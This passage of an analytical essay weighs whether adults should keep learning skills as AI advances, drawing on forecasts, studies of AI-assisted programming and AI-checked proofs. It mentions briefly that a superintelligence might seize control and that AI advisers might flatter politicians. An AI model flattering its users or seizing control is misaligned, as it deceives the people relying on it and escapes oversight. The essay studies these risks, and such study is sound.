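| AI Futures Project | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | 2.2 to 6.5 |

These values assume that each hazard rate stays constant for as long as the person works, which none of the forecasters claims. Still, most of the values are low enough for some adults to reach. A beginner who becomes competent in two years may well do more than twice as much useful work as before. An expert who wants to become slightly better would not reach the value based on Kokotajlo's forecast, but might reach the one based on Erdil's.

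Sceptics give reasons to expect lower hazard rates. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarises the case made by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each further unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and estimate that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The article also lists Ramez Naam's objections from September 2026, including that AI progress showed no sign yet of speeding up. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which counts against that objection but not against the argument about rising costs.

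A superintelligence may also not take over the learner's job as soon as it is built. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Ord compared a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate, who might still need six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. If a learner's work kept its value for three years after superintelligence arrived, the break-even value for two years of study at h = 0.35 would fall from 2.01 to 1.52. This delay would not protect the learner if the superintelligence seized control, the outcome that worries Christiano.

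Forecasts can also change in less time than it takes to finish a course. In early 2026 Kokotajlo gave about a 28% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before the next US president takes office in January 2029. By November the figure for much the same event was over 50%. After METR's report, Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland moved the median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz thinks some people are now overreacting, and warns against plans that need to run past 2027 and against plans that fail if nothing decisive happens that year.

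The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose, and Christiano's has a similar condition. People can therefore change the hazard rate, and some of those who could are adults who have yet to learn much about AI. If a well-informed official helps secure a two-year delay, everybody else gets two more years to learn and to use what they learn. The break-even rule misses this benefit because it treats the arrival date as unaffected by learning.

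### Help that takes decades

Reprogenetics is a much harder test, because it can't help until a new generation has grown up. The author of the *FAQ* nevertheless calculates that it could be valuable. Suppose that smarter people would make the world safe from AGI in 50 years, and that an effort begun now could bring this forward to 40. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it arrives in the decade between those dates is

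0.95^40 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percentage points. At 10% a year, which the author calls an extremely aggressive timeline, it is still about 1 point. One point less risk of extinction would be an enormous benefit.

The calculation counts every arrival of AGI before the safe date as a catastrophe. If only half of them would be, the benefit halves. It also assumes that reprogenetics brings the safe date forward by a decade. Bringing it forward by one year, from year 41 to year 40, lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.6 percentage points if AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and by 0.15 points if that chance is 10%. If Christiano's one in three chance applied every year, the chance of reaching year 40 without AGI would be less than one in ten million. The author also deliberately leaves out the ways in which smarter people might increase the danger, such as by building AGI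 sooner.

One commenter argued that scientists know only the small, separate effects of individual genes, and that combining many of them could have side effects that would take decades to measure. Another expects AI to be able to build its own successors within a few years, but thinks it may learn deep new skills only as fast as it can train each new model. If that is slower than humanity learns them, people might have many more years to contribute.

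A large part of the author's case is that few people work on enhancing human intelligence. The author asks whether a reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th on AI regulation or the 3rd on speeding up that enhancement. The author also supports a pause in AGI development but thinks people would waste it unless they used the time to find a lasting way out of the danger. While a pause held, the hazard rate would be close to zero, and slow ways of making people more capable would lose most of their disadvantage.

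The author is doubtful about enhancing adults instead, partly because there is little data. Geneticists can study intelligence in the enormous number of people already alive. A researcher who tries a new treatment on one adult gets only one result, and the volunteer may score better on a second intelligence test simply through practice. Brain implants might need several tenfold increases in the number of electrodes, each of which could take several years. Better incentives could shorten this, but the author sees little commercial demand for most of these treatments beyond a few illnesses.

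Under the same assumptions, an adult's course of study is much more likely to end before AGI arrives than a child is to grow up by then. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, a two-year course has a 90% chance of ending first, compared with 36% for a child who needs 20 years to grow up. At 10% a year the figures are 81% and 12%, and at one in three a year they are 44% and 0.03%. So even if AGI is likely to arrive too soon for reprogenetics to help, the lawyer can still have close to an even chance of finishing in time, or much better.

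### What an emergency justifies dropping

Some people who expect AI very soon decide that they no longer have time to learn anything beyond their immediate task. Salamon (2022) argued in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* that this depends partly on how long the emergency will last. Skipping a night's sleep may help someone with a deadline in five hours, but will probably harm someone with a deadline in a year.

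Whether learning is worth the time also depends on how well people understand the problem. A homeowner who will lose the house unless they pay the mortgage knows exactly what to do, and might sensibly give up everything else for a dull job with long hours. Salamon thought that nobody understood how to make AI safe that clearly, and that people without such an understanding should mostly keep up their general abilities, even if time is short, because those are more likely to help than whatever they would gain by giving them up. Salamon's list of abilities worth building included deep scientific knowledge, engineering skill and practice at finishing projects in groups.

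Salamon's argument is close to Ord's argument from nearsightedness, but it applies to near threats as well as distant ones. Salamon would not have been surprised if the most dangerous period had been a couple of years away or more than thirty, and suspected that many people exhausting themselves on AI safety could have contributed at least as much within five years by building general capacities. Salamon acknowledged that the evidence was mostly personal observation.

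A commenter called Buck disagreed about the people who were exhausting themselves. Buck suggested that some of them are good enough to hire only if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week. If many more people will soon join the field, an hour of work now is worth much more than an hour later, and such a person might do the most good by working as hard as they can, even at the risk of burning out permanently. In the break-even rule, this means a large g.

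Salamon replied that newcomers who keep thinking and learning can expect to be more productive in two years, which could roughly cancel out the effect of more people arriving. As a caution, Salamon described planning in 2009 to work hard for five or perhaps ten years, and feeling free to cut corners because Salamon expected to be a negligible part of the field after that. In 2022, Salamon still considered the contribution significant. That was a reasonable argument for pacing oneself then, but it is weaker for anyone who now accepts Christiano's forecast for the coming year.

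The best challenge came from a commenter called steven0461, who asked how an hour spent on Egyptology or repairing motorcycles could do more about AI risk than an hour spent thinking about AI risk. Almost any hobby can be excused as building "general capacities", and wasted time matters more in an emergency. The lawyer can better justify spending two years on AI testing, because a legislator deciding what to require needs advice from somebody who understands both the tests and the statute, and may still need it when the course ends. This doesn't settle whether the adviser has to be a person.

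## Which human skills AI can and cannot replace

The replacement claim is that AI will do the learner's work at least as well as the learner. People often respond by pointing to something models still do badly, but they have to keep finding new examples as models improve.

### Fixed answers and emerging goals

*What's worth learning if we have AGI?* (Matuschak, 2024) looks for tasks that people could never hand over completely, however capable AI became. It begins with a task that more capable AI could take over completely. Matuschak asked GPT-4 to translate a fairly complex algorithm from JavaScript into Python. The two languages treat numbers slightly differently, which led to serious bugs in the translation. GPT-4 repeated the mistake even after Matuschak explained it, so Matuschak had to know both languages well enough to find and fix the bugs.

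Matuschak expected that need to disappear, because GPT-4 already had all the information it required and lacked only the reasoning ability. The correct translation follows from the documentation of the two languages, and a model could even prove that the old and new programs behave identically. Fable 5.2 made six working games for an undocumented keyboard, which suggests that models have since become a good deal better at reasoning.

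A composer would struggle to tell an AI what cello concerto to write, partly because music is hard to describe in words, but mostly because the composer doesn't yet know what they want. They try a theme, notice how it fits with the rest of the piece, and change their aim in response. AI can suggest themes at every step, but if the composer drops out of the process, the result will be a different concerto.

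A little notation makes the contrast clearer. Let *I* be all the information available at the start, and let *r*₁ to *r*ₙ be the composer's reactions to successive drafts. Then

best translation = f(I)

best concerto = f(I, r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

A model that reasons well enough can work out the first from *I* alone, but to work out the second it must also be able to predict the reactions.

Matuschak thinks much professional work, including architecture, city planning, business and medicine, resembles the concerto. For instance, programmers have long had tools that turn an exact specification into a correct program, but they seldom use them. Matuschak's explanation is that people mostly discover how they want software to behave by building it. Matuschak's later working note, *What kinds of learning will be valuable in a world with powerful AI?*, adds public policy to the list. A senator who asks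 for a bill to make AI safe may realise only on reading a draft that they care most about who pays when a test turns out to be wrong.

### Taste

Matuschak uses "taste" to mean the skill of steering such work. It consists of a repertoire of ideas and techniques, a sense of what each possible move would do, and the ability to perceive what a move has done. In medicine or business, people might call it professional judgment.

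Someone who wants a picture of two golden retrievers playing chess for a party invitation needs very little taste, because almost any competent picture will do, but an illustrator with a particular effect in mind needs a lot. Saying "I like this" or "I don't" gives a model very little information, since ten such verdicts can single out one option from at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and there are vastly more possible images. A person who can explain what is wrong with a draft and what to try instead rules out far more options each time.

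Matuschak admits that a sufficiently powerful AI might learn a person's taste and produce what they would have chosen. The essay suggests this depends on how personal, demanding and hard to explain the person's intentions are. To write a concerto that captured a composer's inner life, an AI might have to simulate the composer's experience. An architect's work is only partly personal, since a building has to stand up and keep the rain out whatever its owner prefers.

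Politicians leave long records of votes and speeches, so a model might predict a senator's reactions fairly well. But those records show what the senator thought before reading the drafts. If the drafts would have changed the senator's mind, a prediction based on past votes could reflect the old view. A better model might predict the change too, but this would be hard to confirm without showing the senator the drafts.

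### What technical knowledge is still for

Taste doesn't obviously require knowing much technical detail, and Matuschak was unsure how much of today's training would remain useful. Memorising the quadratic formula or the exact grammar of a programming language probably won't. Matuschak's optometrist used to operate a complicated machine that measured short-sightedness. A laser now does this automatically, but Matuschak and the optometrist still discuss the compromises in choosing a prescription.

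One reason to keep technical knowledge is that people need it to form goals. Several digital currencies existed before Bitcoin, but each had an important flaw, and many of these flaws were technical. An inventor with a powerful AI would still have needed to understand such problems to want something like Bitcoin, including how one user can pose as many. The inventor could ask the AI to list the flaws, but would then be learning about them from AI.

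Understanding concepts also helps people apply their experience to new situations. A cook who follows several recipes for braised dishes may learn only those dishes, while one who understands braising can use it with other ingredients. People develop a sense of which move to make by trying moves and watching the results. If AI solves every problem from start to finish, they may never develop that sense, and their existing skills may erode.

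Even routine work can produce unexpected insights. Matuschak sometimes notices an opportunity while doing the mechanical parts of design work, and a doctor may spot something during a routine examination that nobody asked them to look for. This makes it hard to decide in advance which parts of a job are safe to hand over to AI.

Matuschak's last reason is political and draws on the social critics Neil Postman and Ivan Illich. The essay argues that people who understand their tools can shape society according to their own values. If only a few people understand the tools that everybody depends on, they gain power over everyone else. Better AI doesn't weaken this argument, since a model could do every technical job well and still leave most people with no say in which jobs it does. However, the argument requires only that enough people understand the technology to hold those in power to account,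 so it doesn't show that any particular adult has to understand it.

### Diagnosis

Although medicine is on Matuschak's list of professions that need taste, the essay concedes that diagnosis is fairly objective and that AI should in principle be able to match a doctor's conclusion. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that supports this concession. Its MAI-DxO system uses several AI agents to question a simulated patient, order tests and settle on a diagnosis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing Than Real Doctors* gives the results:

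| Cases | MAI-DxO | General physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% correct | 36.1% correct |
| 325 emergency cases | 80.3% correct | 46.8% correct |

The physicians could consult reference materials. Microsoft had already reported a similar result in King and Nori's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025), with up to 85% of the journal's cases diagnosed correctly.

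UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that hospitals usually give cases this difficult to specialists or teams, and that Microsoft tested neither. The comparison therefore partly favors the AI. But the AI's accuracy didn't depend much on Microsoft's special system, since GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9% of the complex cases right. The system added about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost of tests from $8,400 per case to about $5,400.

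MAI-DxO got about 51 of the 304 complex cases wrong. A doctor could still help by catching some of those errors, but would have to know when to doubt the AI. If the doctor overruled it every time they disagreed, the final answers would be the doctor's own, and 36% would be correct. Microsoft scored the doctors and the AI separately, so the results don't show how well doctors can spot the AI's mistakes. A planned trial at a Boston hospital will compare the system's recommendations with doctors' decisions for patients who consent.

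Choosing a treatment is less like translating code, because two patients with the same disease may want different things and may discover what they want only by talking it over. But an AI could also conduct that conversation. The patient's reactions are necessary, while the doctor's are necessary only if the doctor understands something that the patient and the AI would both miss. Similarly, in politics, Matuschak's argument gives the senator a strong reason to learn, but the lawyer who advises the senator is easier to replace.

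### Proofs that nobody has to read

In mathematics, people no longer have to read a proof to know that it is correct. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that a proof that passes this check is guaranteed to establish its stated theorem.

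On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with Claude's help, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check, and was far too long for a person to check. The next day the nonprofit that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

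The kernel can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one people meant. Suppose someone wants a proof that every bridge in a database can carry a lorry, but the code defines "bridge" so strictly that nothing in the database counts as one. The statement is then trivially true and its proof passes, but the proof guarantees nothing about any real bridge.

Mathematicians still check the definitions in AI-written proofs. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP∗ = RE* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote all the Lean code for a theorem connected to quantum computing. One of the mathematicians who proved the original theorem worked with the project team to trace the definitions down to Lean's most basic terms, looking for weakened conclusions and extra assumptions. This takes expert knowledge, but far less work than checking the whole proof.

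A committee of five physicists did similar work on OpenAI's proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use Yang–Mills equations to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and mathematicians wanted proof that the equations define a consistent theory. OpenAI's model produced a proof in ordinary prose on 9 September 2026, and the company finished a Lean version on 16 October, according to a press release quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. The committee confirmed that the Lean code, about a million lines long, matched the problem. Its members wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page prose version, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

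Peter Woit of Columbia University objected that the committee had accepted the wrong kind of existence. Woit's *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* quotes the official description of the prize problem, which excludes "weak existence" unless the proof also establishes further properties. Roughly, a proof of weak existence shows that a series of approximations has some limit, but not much about what the limit is like. This objection can hold even if the code is correct, because it concerns what the problem requires. A model could give an opinion, perhaps a better one than most mathematicians could, but no kernel can certify it, so somebody has to understand both the theorem and the question well enough to judge.

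OpenAI's solution to another prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, had a different fault. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Mathematicians who studied the paper may therefore not have been studying the argument that the computer had checked.

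### What understanding a proof adds

Many mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, not only that it is true. In Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the physicist Vishnu Jejjala describes the Yang–Mills proof as certainty without clarity and contrasts it with the search for a theory of quantum gravity. For Yang–Mills, the model had a known theory, an existing strategy and a precise target. In quantum gravity, physicists don't yet agree on what to prove, so somebody has to choose the right principles first. That may protect human physicists for a while, but METR found that new models design AI evaluations almost well enough to use, which suggests that AI is also improving at work without a precise target.

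Tadeusz Balaban developed the existing Yang–Mills strategy in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If so, a shortage of people with the right knowledge delayed the proof by about 30 years, and AI then made up for the shortage. This supports the replacement claim for problems that are already well defined, though the model still relied on Balaban's work.

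Experts can come to understand an AI proof fairly quickly. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson describes how the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz studied OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Moshkovitz worked with GPT-6 Astra and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture. By the start of November 2026, Moshkovitz had given two well-received talks on the proof and was preparing a two-hour lecture. These researchers already had years of training, so a beginner would need much longer.

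OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) also prompted people to look for explanations. ETH is the hypothesis that the time a computer needs to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. Hundreds of papers had relied on it to argue that other problems, in fields from databases to biology, have no fast solution. OpenAI's model found the refutation on 16 October 2026, and Lean confirmed it the next day. OpenAI then asked outside experts, including the scientists who had proposed ETH, to explain the result, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that three of them asked for all the raw data and wrote that nobody should take their participation as certification.

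Within days, researchers posted simpler proofs that the exponential time hypothesis is false, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A simpler proof helps a database researcher see which old results have lost their support and where a faster method might now be possible. An AI could do much of that work, and may do it first. The researcher's understanding affects outcomes only where people still choose which problems to pursue or whether to rely on the answers.

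STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, still expects authors to understand their work. For 2027 it allows them to use AI but requires a video in which an author explains each paper. The programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write about important problems without understanding them. The rule helps keep people who understand the field in it, but it is too new for anyone to know whether it improves research.

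Years of study also help people recognise which results matter. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes spending a couple of years of graduate school on a problem that OpenAI's models later addressed. Yuen wrote of several results in the same release, "I feel their importance in my bones." A newcomer could ask a model to rank the results, but would have little basis for disputing its ranking.

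### Learning from superhuman AI

Experts can use AI's discoveries to improve their own judgment only if they can learn them. Board games are a good place to test this because AI has clearly surpassed the best human players. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised the Go champion Lee Sedol with a move that players still discuss. A later program, AlphaZero, learned chess entirely by playing against itself.

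In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether some of the world's best chess players could learn ideas from AlphaZero that people hadn't discovered. They searched the program's internal activity for patterns that represented plans. They kept patterns that contained information missing from human games and that they could teach to another AI. For each pattern, they chose chess positions in which AlphaZero's plan depended on it.

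Four grandmasters first tried to find the best move in a set of these positions. Next they saw AlphaZero's calculations for the same positions, and finally they tried new positions based on the same ideas. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. Each player had four puzzles per idea at each stage, which gives these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
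| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The four players together went from 25% correct to 46%. All of them improved, though one did so by only a single puzzle. The study had no comparison group of players who practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The researchers also didn't test whether the players remembered the ideas months later or won more games.

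The players' comments are better evidence that they learned something new. In one position, AlphaZero advanced a pawn in front of its own king, a plan that a grandmaster called "not natural". The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles on this idea but found two in the next four. Another player found the right move at first but missed a related one after the lesson. Several times, players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a more familiar one.

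Chess players can't consult a computer during a tournament game, so an idea from AlphaZero affects the result only if the player has learned it. A senator in a negotiation may also be unable to consult an AI for an hour or two. For most decisions, though, people have time to ask an AI what to do.

### Leaving hard questions to better advisers

A more careful version of the replacement claim is that important decisions require understanding, but not necessarily human understanding. If AI will soon know more than any expert, people could postpone hard questions until they can ask it.

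In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine AI research compressing a century of technological progress into less than a decade and raising one momentous decision after another. They examine a reply a sceptic might make, that the only task that matters beforehand is making sure superintelligent AI does what people intend. On this view, other preparations are useless if that task fails, because the AI takes over, and if it succeeds, the AI can solve the remaining problems.

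MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. If AI is about to become far better at discovering drugs, a chemist who searches for them by hand today can affect only the few years before that happens. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably arrive late, though they would like a few people to become experts in it.

Other problems will arrive before the superintelligent adviser does. For example, a group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country, and could then control the superintelligence as well. Nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power.

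Some opportunities will also disappear. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years. A deal to share power is also easier to reach before anyone knows who will win. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of gaining control of everything. Its expected share is

0.2 × 100% = 20%

so if it dislikes risk, it should prefer a guaranteed 20%. Once it has won, it has no such reason to share.

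People also learn slowly. If they are still in charge after superintelligence arrives, their decisions will depend partly on what they already know and believe, which may not change fast enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think leaders' ability to keep up could depend greatly on whether they have already learned the background. This argument supports adult learning more directly than the rest of their case. Their other examples show that some decisions can't wait, but a sceptic can answer that today's models can already advise on those.

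### What a person must know to use an adviser

People can choose an AI adviser by its record without knowing much about the subject. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI systems could earn trust by making forecasts that people can later check. But comparing advisers this way takes many forecasts. If one adviser is right 90% of the time and another 80%, each needs about 100 checked forecasts before the gap between them is twice its standard error. An adviser on football could build such a record in weeks, but the effects of a new law on AI testing may take years to appear.

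Politicians also learn little about an AI adviser's character from its record of accurate forecasts. Some AI advisers might flatter a politician's views or help the politician pursue their own interests, while others might challenge them. Politicians can already choose impartial experts, but MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that they often prefer loyal acquaintances who share their ideology. Politicians who want agreement could choose an AI on the same basis. Avoiding this depends more on their willingness to hear that they are wrong than on their technical knowledge.

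Knowing more about a subject helps people question the advice. Matuschak cites studies by the psychologist Gary Klein in which intelligence officers noticed different things in their data depending on how they framed the situation, and experts did better largely because they had more frames. A senator who knows nothing about testing might accept a report that a model passed every test. The lawyer might ask whether the company tested the version it now sells, and who would be liable if it hadn't.

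The senator could also ask a second AI to look for weaknesses in the report. The senator would then need to know less, and a good enough second AI may replace the lawyer. But when the two disagree, the senator still has to decide between them, which can be hard for an outsider. The dispute over Yang–Mills theory, for example, depends on which meaning of "existence" a problem requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that rapid change could make conflicting advice harder to judge, even when much of it is sound.

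AI can teach people some of what they need. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Follow-up work suggested that the conversations worked mainly because the AI cited relevant facts. People can evidently learn from an AI adviser in a single conversation, though one that made false claims might also change their minds.

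People may not always have time to learn what they need before making a decision. Robert F. Kennedy, who helped negotiate during the Cuban missile crisis, thought the Americans would have chosen a far riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if history had run ten times faster, the whole crisis would have lasted 31 hours. An official who already understood the weapons and the people involved could spend those hours weighing advice rather than learning enough to understand it.

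Good advice also has no effect if officials can't get it or won't act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the most powerful models available to the public. They want governments to change the rules and start training staff now, so officials are familiar with AI advice before they urgently need it.

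## How human learning sets the pace of AI adoption

The civil servants who can't easily use the best models illustrate adoption lag, the delay between a technology becoming available and people using it widely and well. If people spend much of that delay learning, important outcomes could remain undecided for years after the AI that will change them exists. Slow learning, which is the timing claim's reason for expecting adults to have no effect, would then help determine when AI has its effects.

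### From a capability to its effects

The best-known modern version of this reply is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society profoundly, but over decades, even if models improve quickly.

They divide the process into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies build products around it, individuals learn what the products are good for, and organisations and governments then change how they work. In slides on the essay, Narayanan used programming as an example. Language models came first, then code editors built around them, then individuals making simple apps.

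Putting a diagnostic model to use in a hospital could take much longer than developing it. Even if the model is very accurate in evaluations, a company still has to connect it to patient records, and doctors have to learn which of its mistakes to look for. The hospital has to decide who orders the medical tests the model recommends, and insurers and courts have to settle who pays when it is wrong. A better model would speed up only some of this work.

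In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish individual learning from changes that institutions have to agree on. Individual habits change slowly but fairly predictably, while institutions may not change at all. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

The main historical comparison for AI adoption is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David analysed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but many owners who bought electric motors used them to turn the same shafts. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey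 factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Around 1900, electric motors supplied about 5% of the power driving American factory machinery. Productivity surged only in the 1920s, when the motors' share had passed half.

David attributed part of the delay to learning, because architects and engineers had to work out the new design in many kinds of factory before enough people had the experience to spread it. But owners also kept their old factories, which still worked and weren't worth replacing. So the 40-year delay doesn't measure learning time alone. An office can adopt AI without replacing its building, and AI can help plan the reorganisation, which an electric motor couldn't.

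AI companies can also release a new model to hundreds of millions of people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access isn't the same as use. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5 with a feature that chose a thinking model automatically. Most of those users hadn't learned anything new, because OpenAI had removed the need to. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since it means a company can sometimes shorten an adoption lag by redesigning the product.

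### Do people get more from AI with practice?

The best evidence comes from programmers, who adopted AI early and whose software records much of what they do. Fortune reported that in METR's early 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they had expected to be faster. The tools they used are now nearly two years old.

METR started a follow-up trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI than without it, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown. The true gains were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do unaided.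 The returning developers may have improved through practice, but the tools had also improved since the first trial.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company for 28 months. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before accepting it. The average rose from 21 a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from splitting the work into smaller pieces.

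To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and allowed for changes among colleagues in the same month. In simplified form, their model was

log(pull requests) = a + b × (uses AI) + c × log(1 + AI-written lines so far)

Here, *a* covers the developer's usual output and anything that affected everyone that month. The estimate for *b* was 0.11, so output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI. The estimate for *c* was 0.025, so each doubling of the code a developer had produced with AI was associated with about 1.7% more pull requests. By April 2026 the two effects together came to 46%, most of it from accumulated use. In a separate month-by-month estimate, the gain was about 50% after three months of use and 100% after nine.

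This looks like a learning curve, but c may not measure learning. Productive developers write more code overall, including with AI, and the models also improved during the same months. He and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of new models by looking for jumps in output after each release, but output jumped as much after the date of an invented release in August 2025 as after the real ones. Under two stricter methods, the estimated effect of adopting AI fell to between 14% and 18% and was no longer clearly different from zero.

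Anthropic (2026) avoided part of this problem by comparing new and experienced users in the same week of February 2026, when they had access to the same models. Conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude, if the user had signed up at least six months earlier. The gap was 3 points between people doing the same narrowly defined task, and 4 after further adjustments for country, type of use and choice of model. Early users may have been more skilled from the start, and those who got poor results may have left, so practice probably explains only part of this fairly small gap.

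People who had used AI longer also reported larger gains in METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, in which the typical respondent thought AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. But developers in METR's first trial had overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about this error, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey.

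Learning which tasks to give AI may matter more than practice using it. *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, describes an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. Every firm got technical training, access to leading models and credits to pay for them. A randomly chosen group also studied how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business methods.

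The firms that studied the examples found 44% more uses for AI and completed 12% more tasks. They were also 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. The most successful firms had the largest revenue gains, so a typical firm may have gained much less. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that one startup with no technical staff used AI to check compliance and price bids, and went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme.

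The researchers assigned firms at random and gave them all the same tools, so their experiment is much better evidence that learning changes results than the comparisons of new and experienced users. The result also weakens the case for a long delay, because if startups can learn this much in ten weeks, some adoption lags may last months rather than decades. A hospital would take longer, since it has patients to protect and can't reorganise itself as freely as a startup.

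### Where faster work gets stuck

Even when people use AI well, the rest of an organisation may not keep up. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, who was less likely to be using the same tools privately.

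Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (small recorded changes to code). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. In four online app stores, the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. Either many of the extra apps were poor or customers hadn't found them yet.

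Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by treating AI output and human effort as complements, like cars and drivers. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. For a single stage of production, with equal weight on each, this gives

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the code that arrives, H is the human effort of reviewing and releasing it, and Y is finished software. All three start at 1. If X rises to 2.8, matching the measured rise in commits, Y rises by only 24%. Even with unlimited code, it would rise by just 26%. But if reviewers also became twice as effective, Y would reach about 2.3. The equal weights are only an illustration, but they show why learning can become more valuable when AI speeds up everything around it.

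However, the shortage could be of time rather than knowledge, and a company can respond by removing people from the process instead of waiting for them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers commented on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, though this measure would miss faults that take longer to appear.

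### Effects that don't wait for users

The main objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that future AI may need much less from its users. A model that learned on the job like a new employee could study an office's routines and look for uses itself, so the staff would not have to. If it could also connect itself to the office's software, that would remove another part of the delay in adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on AI lie outside the system, in laws, institutions and access to the physical world, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. But they admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

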